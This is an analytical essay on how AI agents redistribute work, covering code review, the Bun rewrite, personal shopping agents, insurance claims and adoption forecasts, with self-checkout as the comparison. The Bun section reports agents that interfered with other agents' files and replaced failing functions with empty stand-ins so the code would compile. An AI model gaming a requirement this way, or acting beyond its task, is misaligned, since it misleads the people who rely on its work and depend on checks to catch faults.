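Programmers have used agents more than most workers, and their tools record much of what they do. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told them to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI.

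The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, about twice the 21.2 a month in early 2025. To estimate how much of this rise came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers' output in the same month. Their main estimate is a 46 percent increase from using AI. The rest of the rise occurred across all developers at once, and may also have come partly from AI, for example through better models.

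The number of people reviewing code grew by only half while pull requests tripled, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Applied to the growth in volume, these percentages give a rough count:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
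|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, while the number of changes no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold. Software took over much of the checking and by the end reviewed about 84 percent of pull requests.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which suggests that the missing reviews did no sudden damage. But this measure counts only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. He and colleagues point out that it misses defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company also offered unusually good conditions for AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects. Developers gained much less in its older code.

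Despite the time savings, developers worked about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on one AI coding tool, or about $19 per pull request.

Open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. But weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific people may account for it.

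### Work that lands on colleagues

A software company at least expects colleagues to check each other's code. In other jobs, someone can send a colleague a long AI-written report without reading it closely, and the colleague has to work out what is wrong or missing. The sender's own calculation leaves out this time, just as a supermarket's leaves out the shopper's. Counting it gives a stricter test, with C for the time that colleagues lose:

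S + V + pR + C < D

The consulting company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford surveyed 1,150 American desk workers about what they call "workslop", AI output that looks finished but doesn't move the task forward. According to their 2025 article in Harvard Business Review, 40 percent had received some in the previous month, and each case took them almost two hours on average to deal with. If the sender saved an hour by using AI, total work still rose by about an hour. The two-hour figure is rough, because respondents estimated the time from memory and judged for themselves what counted as workslop. BetterUp also sells workplace coaching, so it has an interest in finding problems in offices.

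Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that engineers sometimes end up helping co-workers finish incomplete software made with AI, according to Scientific American. Some open-source projects also say that weak AI-written submissions take up their main developers' time. Volunteers who maintain popular programs can't easily avoid this work, because they have to read a submission to find out that it's bad.

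### More code but few more releases

Checking is one of several steps between writing code and giving people something they can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. The number of saved changes, a measure of coding activity, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete lines of code, by 140 percent once developers also had agents that work alongside them, and by 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

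The gains shrank at each later stage. Demirer's business school, MIT Sloan, reports 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. Demirer and his coauthors explain this with a *weak link*, meaning that people still do some steps and those steps limit the whole process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI became 10 percent cheaper relative to people, firms would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5 percent.

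A simplified version shows how strong this limit is. Let A be the effort supplied by AI and H the effort supplied by people, give them equal weight, and start both at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If H stays the same, a 180 percent rise in A raises output by about 24 percent, and no rise in A can raise output by more than 26 percent. The equal weights are an assumption, but the 24 percent is close to the 30 percent that the study found for releases. To release much more, developers would have to automate the human steps or spend more time on them.

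More releases may not help users much either. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. If people are dividing the same time among more apps, much of the extra work has produced little for them. Some new apps may still suit their few users better than anything that existed before, which total use would not show.

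### Faster ideas and slower experiments

For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

A longer backlog doesn't itself shift work onto scientists, since no one is making them test every idea. But it limits what they can achieve with the hours they save. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a month gets no more results if its researchers think of twenty hypotheses instead of twelve, although it may choose better ones. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI helps less with laboratory work.

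The scientists also spent substantial time verifying AI output, which offset some of the gains, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. The count leaves out any checking they did outside the chat, such as rerunning a calculation or reading a cited paper.

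Both studies come from companies that sell AI, Google and OpenAI, and the seven hours is the scientists' own estimate, which can be badly wrong. He and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the research group METR in which experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is a good reason to prefer measured times to remembered ones. Shoppers can also mistakenly believe that self-checkout saved them time.

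### How close is the work to finished?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65 percent of the criteria Epoch would apply to a person's work.

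Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, well above the best result a few weeks earlier, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

A draft that meets 82 percent of the criteria saves less than 82 percent of the work, because someone has to find what's missing. Epoch found that the models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. A reviewer can spot a wrong number on the page, but may have to go through the data again, repeating much of the original task, to notice that the most important result is absent. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to grade its own draft wouldn't solve the problem.

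On the other hand, Epoch's standard is for finished work. An employee who gets a useful first draft in minutes may save hours even if no draft is good enough to publish. Measuring the time saved would require timing employees with and without the drafts.

### A case where most of the work went

Checking can also take little work, even for a very large job. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of about 535,000 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. This had caused many crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used agents to translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many such errors automatically.

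The work took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns and had it write a guide for the other agents. Then, for each file, one agent wrote the translation, two more looked for faults, and a fourth made corrections. Sumner mostly monitored the process and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

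Some agents ran commands that interfered with other agents' files. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which technically met the request. Sumner therefore kept specifying the task for most of the 11 days.

The project succeeded largely because Bun already had an extensive set of automatic tests, written in a different language from the program itself. By writing them, earlier developers had in effect done most of the checking in advance. On Linux the tests made almost 1.4 million checks, and Sumner merged the new version only after it had passed all the tests on every platform, with none skipped or deleted. Reading the million new lines instead would have taken about 2,000 hours, or a working year, at an assumed 500 lines an hour.

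| | With agents | By hand, as Sumner estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | About a year |
| People | One engineer, monitoring closely | Three engineers who know the code |
| AI cost | About $165,000 at list prices | None |
| Known new faults | 19, all since fixed | Unknown |

Three engineers would work roughly 700 days in a year. Even if the team spent another 100 days on repairs and security checks, the agents would have saved more than four-fifths of the labor. The 700-day estimate is uncertain, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. But the new version runs outside the company. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, examined a copy of Anthropic's coding tool in July and found evidence that it already used the new version of Bun.

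Sumner also says that the team would never have done the rewrite by hand, because it would have meant a year without improvements for users. The agents therefore made a new project possible rather than saving the team 700 days of planned work. The project added 11 days of close supervision and then months of cleanup to the team's work. The new version fixed 128 bugs and used less memory, so the users, who did none of the work, probably gained the most.

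### Agents that take work back from customers

Agents could take over some of the work that companies have shifted onto customers over the past century. They could compare prices, fill in forms, cancel subscriptions and wait on hold. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. OpenAI introduced them in September 2026 and on December 2 opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its rival, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA, a Singapore news channel. The sign-ups indicate interest, but they don't measure how many tasks people delegated or how much time they saved.

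Waiting on hold is the easiest of these tasks to delegate because the user has almost nothing to specify and only needs to check whether someone has answered. It doesn't require an advanced agent. Since 2020, Google's Pixel phones have been able to wait on hold and alert the owner when someone picks up.

Canceling a subscription is easy to check, since the company usually sends a confirmation. Shopping varies more. Reordering the same detergent takes little explanation, but someone buying a sofa may not know what they want until they have looked at twenty. Choosing is most of that buyer's task, and an agent that returns one sofa leaves it to them.

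Connecting accounts also makes an agent's mistakes more serious. A user can correct a wrong price in a spreadsheet, but if the agent buys the wrong flight, the user may lose hundreds of dollars and have to call the airline. Users can require the agent to ask before each purchase, which reduces this risk but adds to their work.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, consider what happens when many people have such agents. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist partly because using markets is costly, for instance when finding a seller and agreeing on terms. Agents could greatly reduce these *transaction costs*. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to weigh the effort an agent saves against how well it decides, and so to delegate more when a slightly worse choice doesn't matter much. They also distinguish agents that work inside one company's platform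 from agents that can compare several platforms and so are more likely to find a better deal.

Reducing the effort a task takes can create new problems, including what Shahidi and colleagues call congestion. Suppose a homeowner who would have asked three plumbers for a quote has an agent ask thirty, and each plumber spends ten minutes replying. The homeowner does less work, but the plumbers' total rises from 30 minutes to five hours for the same repair. Work has shifted in the opposite direction, from a customer to businesses. Plumbers may respond by charging for quotes or by using agents of their own.

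Phone lines could become congested too. Agents wouldn't hang up after a long wait on hold, so more calls would stay in the queue and people without agents would wait longer. People whose agents called their health insurers for them might recover much of the time they now spend on the phone. But some people would also pursue disputed claims they now give up on, which would help those who are owed money but give insurers more disputes to handle.

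### When companies turn agents away

Companies don't have to cooperate with AI agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an agent that could shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon objected that the agent didn't identify itself. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. In early 2026, eBay changed its user agreement to ban automated buying agents that don't have its permission.

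Companies are reasonably cautious, because a thief could claim to be acting for a bank's customer. But they also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Amazon sells advertising to people who browse its site, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest detergent is unlikely to be swayed by ads. Companies that earn money from customers who forget to cancel could lose some of it if agents cancelled for them.

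Blocking returns the work to the user, who also loses the time spent delegating. If companies turn the agent away with probability b and the user then does the task alone, delegating pays only when

S + V + pR < (1 − b)D

Suppose reordering detergent takes three minutes by hand, or a minute and a half with an agent, counting instructions, approval and occasional returns. The agent saves time only if it gets through on more than half of orders, since the user has to place the rest by hand. A billing dispute that takes 40 minutes by phone, and four minutes to delegate and check, is worth delegating even if companies block eight agents out of ten. Blocking therefore discourages people from using agents most for quick purchases. To discourage them from using agents for long calls, companies would have to block almost every agent.

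Early results for purchases were weak even when the retailer cooperated. Walmart let people buy about 200,000 products inside ChatGPT, and an executive told Wired in March 2026 that shoppers there completed purchases a third as often as those who clicked through to Walmart's site. These shoppers still chose the products themselves, so the figure is better evidence about buying inside a chatbot than about agents that shop alone, and it predates Dots and Muse. But it suggests that shoppers don't always prefer the method with the fewest steps, perhaps because they want to see the basket, the delivery date and the total before they pay.

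## What does this record imply for forecasts of how AI agents will spread?

Someone who connects an agent to a shopping account, tries it once and goes back to the website still counts as a user of AI agents. Even a correct forecast of how many people will use agents could therefore leave it unclear how much work agents will do.

Forecasts often treat four quantities as one, though they can change independently. *Adoption* is the share of firms or people that use a technology at all, and the *share of tasks handled* is the fraction of the relevant work it does. *Paid hours saved* is the drop in the hours firms pay for, while *total work saved* also counts changes in the time customers and users spend.

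### What 96 percent adoption leaves open

Self-checkout in American grocery stores scores very differently on the four.

| Quantity | Estimate for self-checkout | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 96% of stores | Industry measure |
| Share of tasks handled | 29% of transactions | Industry measure |
| Paid hours saved | Up to about 20% of checkout hours | Rough calculation |
| Total work saved | Between a 4% fall and a 2% rise in work at the checkout | Rough calculation |

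In the earlier example of a two-minute basket, self-checkout cut paid labor by about 70 percent. If it did this for 29 percent of baskets, checkout hours would fall by 0.29 × 0.70, or about 20 percent. This estimate is generous because it assumes the machines are always busy and shoppers bring them baskets of average size. If checkouts use a quarter of a store's paid hours, the store would save at most 5 percent of its hours.

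In that example, total work rose by 7 percent per self-checkout basket, or 2 percent across all baskets. If shoppers take 60 seconds longer than a cashier, rather than 100, total work falls by about 12 percent per self-checkout basket, or 4 percent across all baskets. Neither estimate includes changes in queuing time. So after nearly four decades, with machines in almost every store, it isn't clear whether they have reduced total work.

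In 1999, when 6 percent of American supermarkets had self-checkout machines, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that nearly all of them would. That forecast would have been little help to a cashier trying to work out what would happen to her job.

### Why imperfect machines spread

*The parable of the supermarket self-checkout* (2026), from The Economist's management column, Bartleby, offers an explanation of why most retailers have self-checkout machines even though they scan more slowly than a skilled cashier, threaten jobs and make theft easier. The main reason is that they need far fewer staff per customer. Because grocery is so competitive, supermarkets had a strong reason to keep the machines even while customers complained. This gave shoppers time to get used to them and manufacturers time to improve them.

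The column then attributes the slow pace to trade-offs. Retailers want low costs, decent service and little inventory loss, but improving one often worsens another. Fewer cashiers means more theft, and the scales and exit gates that deter thieves also slow down honest shoppers. Technologies that avoid the trade-off, such as Amazon's walk-out stores, have been too expensive for selling cheap groceries. NCR Voyix is instead working on overhead cameras that recognize items without scanning, which fit shoppers' existing habits.

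This explanation fits the evidence on self-checkout well. It also explains Dollar General's reversal, since a small store that needs one employee anyway can't have fewer staff per customer. But it concerns the firm's costs, so it predicts adoption and perhaps paid hours. It gives no reason to expect total work to fall.

The column doesn't discuss AI agents, and its argument applies to some of them better than others. A company that installs AI customer service needs fewer staff per customer, as a supermarket does, and faces similar trade-offs. If it lets the AI issue refunds freely, it pays for more mistakes, but if it requires a photograph of every broken plate, customers do more work. A personal agent replaces the unpaid time of the person who chose to use it, so its spread depends on whether that person finds it worthwhile.

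### Questions a forecaster can answer

The earlier cases suggest six questions that help predict more than adoption. Here they are applied to a traveler's own agent that books trips and a health insurer's AI that decides claims.

| Question | Travel booking | Health insurance claims |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the remaining work? | The traveler, who describes the trip and approves it | The patient, who supplies records and appeals, and the insurer's staff |
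| Who pays for errors? | Unsettled | The patient, if the insurer wrongly rejects a claim and nobody corrects it |
| How cheap is checking? | Cheap for dates and prices, expensive for whether a better hotel existed | Cheap for the insurer on routine claims, expensive for the patient |
| Can users refuse? | Yes, by booking the usual way | Rarely, and often only by changing insurer |
| How many fallback staff? | Few for booking, more when a trip goes wrong | Many, because the hard claims remain |
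| Do rules demand people? | Seldom for the booking itself | Sometimes, for refusals of care |

When travelers began booking online, they took over much of the work of arranging trips from travel agents. An AI agent would therefore mostly save customers' labor and save airlines and hotels few paid hours. Travelers can also refuse to hand this work to AI, and many still do. *More than 70% of travellers rely on AI for planning* (webindia123, 2026) reports a survey in which 71 percent were comfortable letting AI suggest initial ideas, but only half would let it book a flight or hotel, or handle a disruption during the trip.

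Travel companies have a stake in how AI agents spread. PYMNTS's *AI Can Plan the Trip but Booking Holdings Wants the Transaction* (2026) describes Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com, as betting that the value lies in what happens after an AI recommends a trip. Its rival Expedia, which has a commercial interest in the result, reported that 70 percent of travelers prefer trusted travel companies to AI chatbots for bookings, according to Hospitality Net's *AI at Explore 2026* (2026). Ehsan's *How Booking Holdings and Expedia Are Taking Opposite Bets on AI* (2026) recounts how the two companies responded in opposite ways when Meta introduced its shopping agent. One strategy could leave a company badly exposed if Meta bypassed booking companies. Since even these two companies disagree about what to do, forecasters should be unsure how often agents will be able to complete bookings.

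Nobody has settled who pays when an agent books a trip for the wrong week. *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) forecasts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for agents' purchases. Until someone settles this, cautious travelers have good reason to check everything themselves.

Insurance claims are closer to self-checkout, because the insurer chooses the system and the patient has to deal with its decisions. In an invented example, AI cuts the insurer's staff time from ten minutes per claim to two, saving 800 minutes per 100 claims. It also wrongly rejects three more claims in every 100, and each appeal takes the patient three hours and the insurer's staff one hour. The appeals add 720 minutes, so total work falls by only 80 minutes. With four more wrong rejections instead of three, total work rises by 160 minutes, while the insurer still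 saves 560. If patients give up instead of appealing, the insurer saves even more and the patients pay bills it should have covered.

Rules can limit what insurers automate. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, so a health plan there can't let software refuse care as unnecessary. Approvals are easier to automate. A forecaster might therefore expect insurers to adopt AI quickly for approving routine claims, but to save less on staff than that adoption would suggest.

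### An illustrative forecast for travel booking

This forecast covers the flights and hotels that American leisure travelers will book online in December 2028. It multiplies several assumptions together. The 50 percent in the slow case matches the traveler survey, and the other numbers are all invented to show the method.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Travelers willing to let an agent book | 50% | 80% |
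| Willing travelers who connect one | 50% | 80% |
| Share of their bookings they delegate | 40% | 70% |
| Delegated bookings that go through | 75% | 90% |
| **Adoption** | 25% | 64% |
| **Share of bookings handled** | 7.5% | 40% |
| **Change in paid time on calls** | +2% | +4% |
| **Change in total work** | −4% | −30% |

Booking by hand takes 45 minutes in both cases. With an agent, it takes the traveler 20 minutes in the slow case and 10 in the fast one, including giving instructions, checking the result and correcting occasional errors. Each booking that an agent fails to complete wastes five minutes. For every 100 bookings, travelers save about 175 minutes in the slow case and 1,390 in the fast one.

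Paid time rises slightly because 3 percent of the agents' bookings in the slow case, and 1 percent in the fast one, lead to an extra 15-minute call. Without agents, there are ten such calls per 100 bookings. The forecast leaves out the companies' own use of AI on their phone lines, which could easily reduce paid time by more than the agents' bookings add.

A 70 percent chance of the slow case and a 30 percent chance of the fast one seems reasonable for a date only two years away. PwC, which sells advice on the subject, says in *How AI agents are changing who books travel and how* (2026) that agents are starting to book travel for consumers. But Expedia's chief executive, Ariane Gorin, said in November that agents had not yet changed customers' booking decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Expedia CEO Says AI Agents Have Yet to Change Booking Habits* (2026).

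With those odds, the expected share of bookings handled by agents is 17 percent, more than twice the share in the most likely case. A hotel chain planning its website could reasonably use the slow case, but one deciding how much to spend on preparing for agents should give the fast case substantial weight. The adoption figure alone would mislead both, because in the slow case a quarter of travelers have agents but agents make only one in thirteen bookings.

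### Why the comparison with checkout machines may fail

A forecast based on self-checkout could badly underestimate AI. After almost 40 years, checkout machines still handle produce such as lemons poorly, partly because stores replace the machines slowly. When an AI company improves its model, every agent that runs on it can improve within days, without stores having to replace equipment. General-purpose AI can also take on tasks it previously left to people, whereas a checkout machine that gets better at scanning still can't do age checks.

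The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest tasks, measured in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
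| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Nothing large yet (most forecasters) | Nothing large yet |

Forecasts for mathematics missed by even more than the table suggests. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that it would be about 2054 before AI solved an open problem like the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

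Anyone who argues that agents will stay unreliable for years because checkout machines did should take this record seriously. But the forecasts were furthest off on what AI can do, closer on how much people use it, and about right on jobs and GDP. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, including his own. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

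The second problem with the comparison is that AI can also do the checking. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10 percent of tasks and a second agent misses a fifth of those mistakes. Then 2 percent of tasks contain an undetected mistake. A third agent that also misses a fifth, independently of the second, would reduce this to 0.4 percent. A shopper or attendant could not check every basket three times for a few cents.

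This works only if the agents miss different things. If the checkers all overlook the same mistakes, adding more leaves the figure at 2 percent, and Epoch AI found that models tended to prefer their own output to better human work. The Bun rewrite avoided this problem because people had written its tests before the agents started. Agents are therefore likely to check each other best where a test can settle the question, which includes much software and bookkeeping but probably not choosing a honeymoon hotel.

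The most serious objection seems to be that users can also have their own agents. Stores that bought checkout machines had little reason to consider shoppers' time, but someone who pays $20 a month for a personal agent considers their own, as a family does when it buys a washing machine. If a company makes its claims process more tedious, the customer's agent can fill in the extra forms. Fewer people then give up, so the company saves less and might drop some of the forms. How far this goes depends on whether companies let customers' agents use their systems and on who can afford a good agent.

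### Does capability or organization set the pace?

Todd's scorecard suggests that forecasters should expect more from AI than they instinctively do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society is transformed. Narayanan and Kapoor argued for a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

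Kapoor and colleagues use drug development as their example. AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They don't treat such obstacles as permanent, and want people to ask how trials could become faster. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had agents try open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They have a stake in this view because they were announcing a new research organization built around these ideas, but they plan to repeat the tests with better models.

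Self-checkout gives some support to forecasts that AI agents will spread slowly because people and organizations take time to adapt. The machines took well over a decade to become common, while stores worked out where to put them and shoppers learned to use them. But early machines were also expensive and not very good, so the delay doesn't show that habits were the main obstacle. It should be easier to tell the two explanations apart with AI, because the technology is improving much faster than organizations usually change.

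### What firms report about AI and agents

Surveys of firms give some evidence of how fast AI is spreading, but few ask specifically about agents. In McKinsey's annual survey, 40 percent of respondents from organizations with over $1 billion in yearly revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that the share stayed at 22 percent at smaller organizations. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* draws on a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans.

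Published adoption rates for AI of any kind vary widely. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared surveys from late 2025 that put adoption at 18, 41, 54 and 78 percent. The 18 percent is a share of firms, and the 41 percent is a share of workers using generative AI. The two highest figures weight firms by employment, with 54 percent for generative AI and 78 percent for AI in general. Weighting can make a large difference. If one firm has 91 employees, nine others have one each, and only the largest uses AI, adoption is 10 percent of firms but 91 percent when weighted by employment.

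Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that 55.9 percent of American businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September, but some of them may hardly use it. Benaich is an investor, but his advice to state the population, period and definition beside every percentage would improve most forecasts.

A change in a survey's wording can also look like growth in AI use. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the bureau's survey of firms with at least 250 employees. About 12 percent used AI in September 2025, and about 30 percent in February 2026. Between those dates, the bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. The wording then stayed the same from February to October, and the share still rose quickly, to 40.7 percent. The bureau changed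 the wording again on October 19, to "Super Intelligence", because of an executive order.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in no more than three business functions, and 66 percent used it only to help with tasks, not to replace or create them. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. The survey's response rate was about 10 percent, though roughly 117,000 businesses responded.

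AI has had little effect on employment so far. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that in the Census survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their employment, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. These are shares of firms, so they don't show how many jobs changed, and a firm that leaves vacancies open may report no change. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in it, were more likely to report job cuts. If that pattern holds as firms expand their use, the current figures will understate the eventual effect.

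*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, they predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

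Firms have a mixed record of predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed reports a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expectations with what happened six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to use it, and just over 21 percent did. So firms at first overestimated how soon they would use AI, even as forecasters were underestimating what it could do.

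None of these surveys measures total work. A forecaster can get new adoption figures every two weeks, but would have to guess whether a claims department's new AI saved its customers any time.

### Observations that would separate the two views

Higher benchmark scores and rising adoption won't settle the disagreement, because both views predict them. Layoff announcements are poor evidence too. Commonwealth Bank, for example, attributed job cuts to its AI and soon reversed them.

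The timing of changes in use would be more informative. If capability sets the pace, the share of tasks that firms hand to agents should jump across many kinds of firms within a few months of the release of a much better model. If organizations set the pace, firms with access to the same model should differ widely for years, and those that reorganize their work should pull ahead. Researchers could test this by repeatedly asking the same firms what share of a particular task, such as approving refunds, agents complete without a person.

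An employer could also help to distinguish these views by timing its reviewers on comparable tasks every few months. Todd's record makes it plausible that the human share of checking will shrink quickly, even on open-ended tasks. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, agents will do far more work but people will stay busy reviewing it, at least where no test can settle whether the work is good.

Customer service offers an especially clear test. In the 2024 Taobao experiment, a person had to step in for 65 percent of the chats that the AI began. Repeating the experiment with a current model and the same mix of problems would show how much of that was due to the older model's limitations. If the share fell to 10 percent but the company still needed nearly as many staff, because of rules, angry customers or refunds that someone had to authorize, the result would support Kapoor and colleagues' view.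 If the company no longer needed the staff either, the history of self-checkout would be a poor guide to how AI agents will spread.
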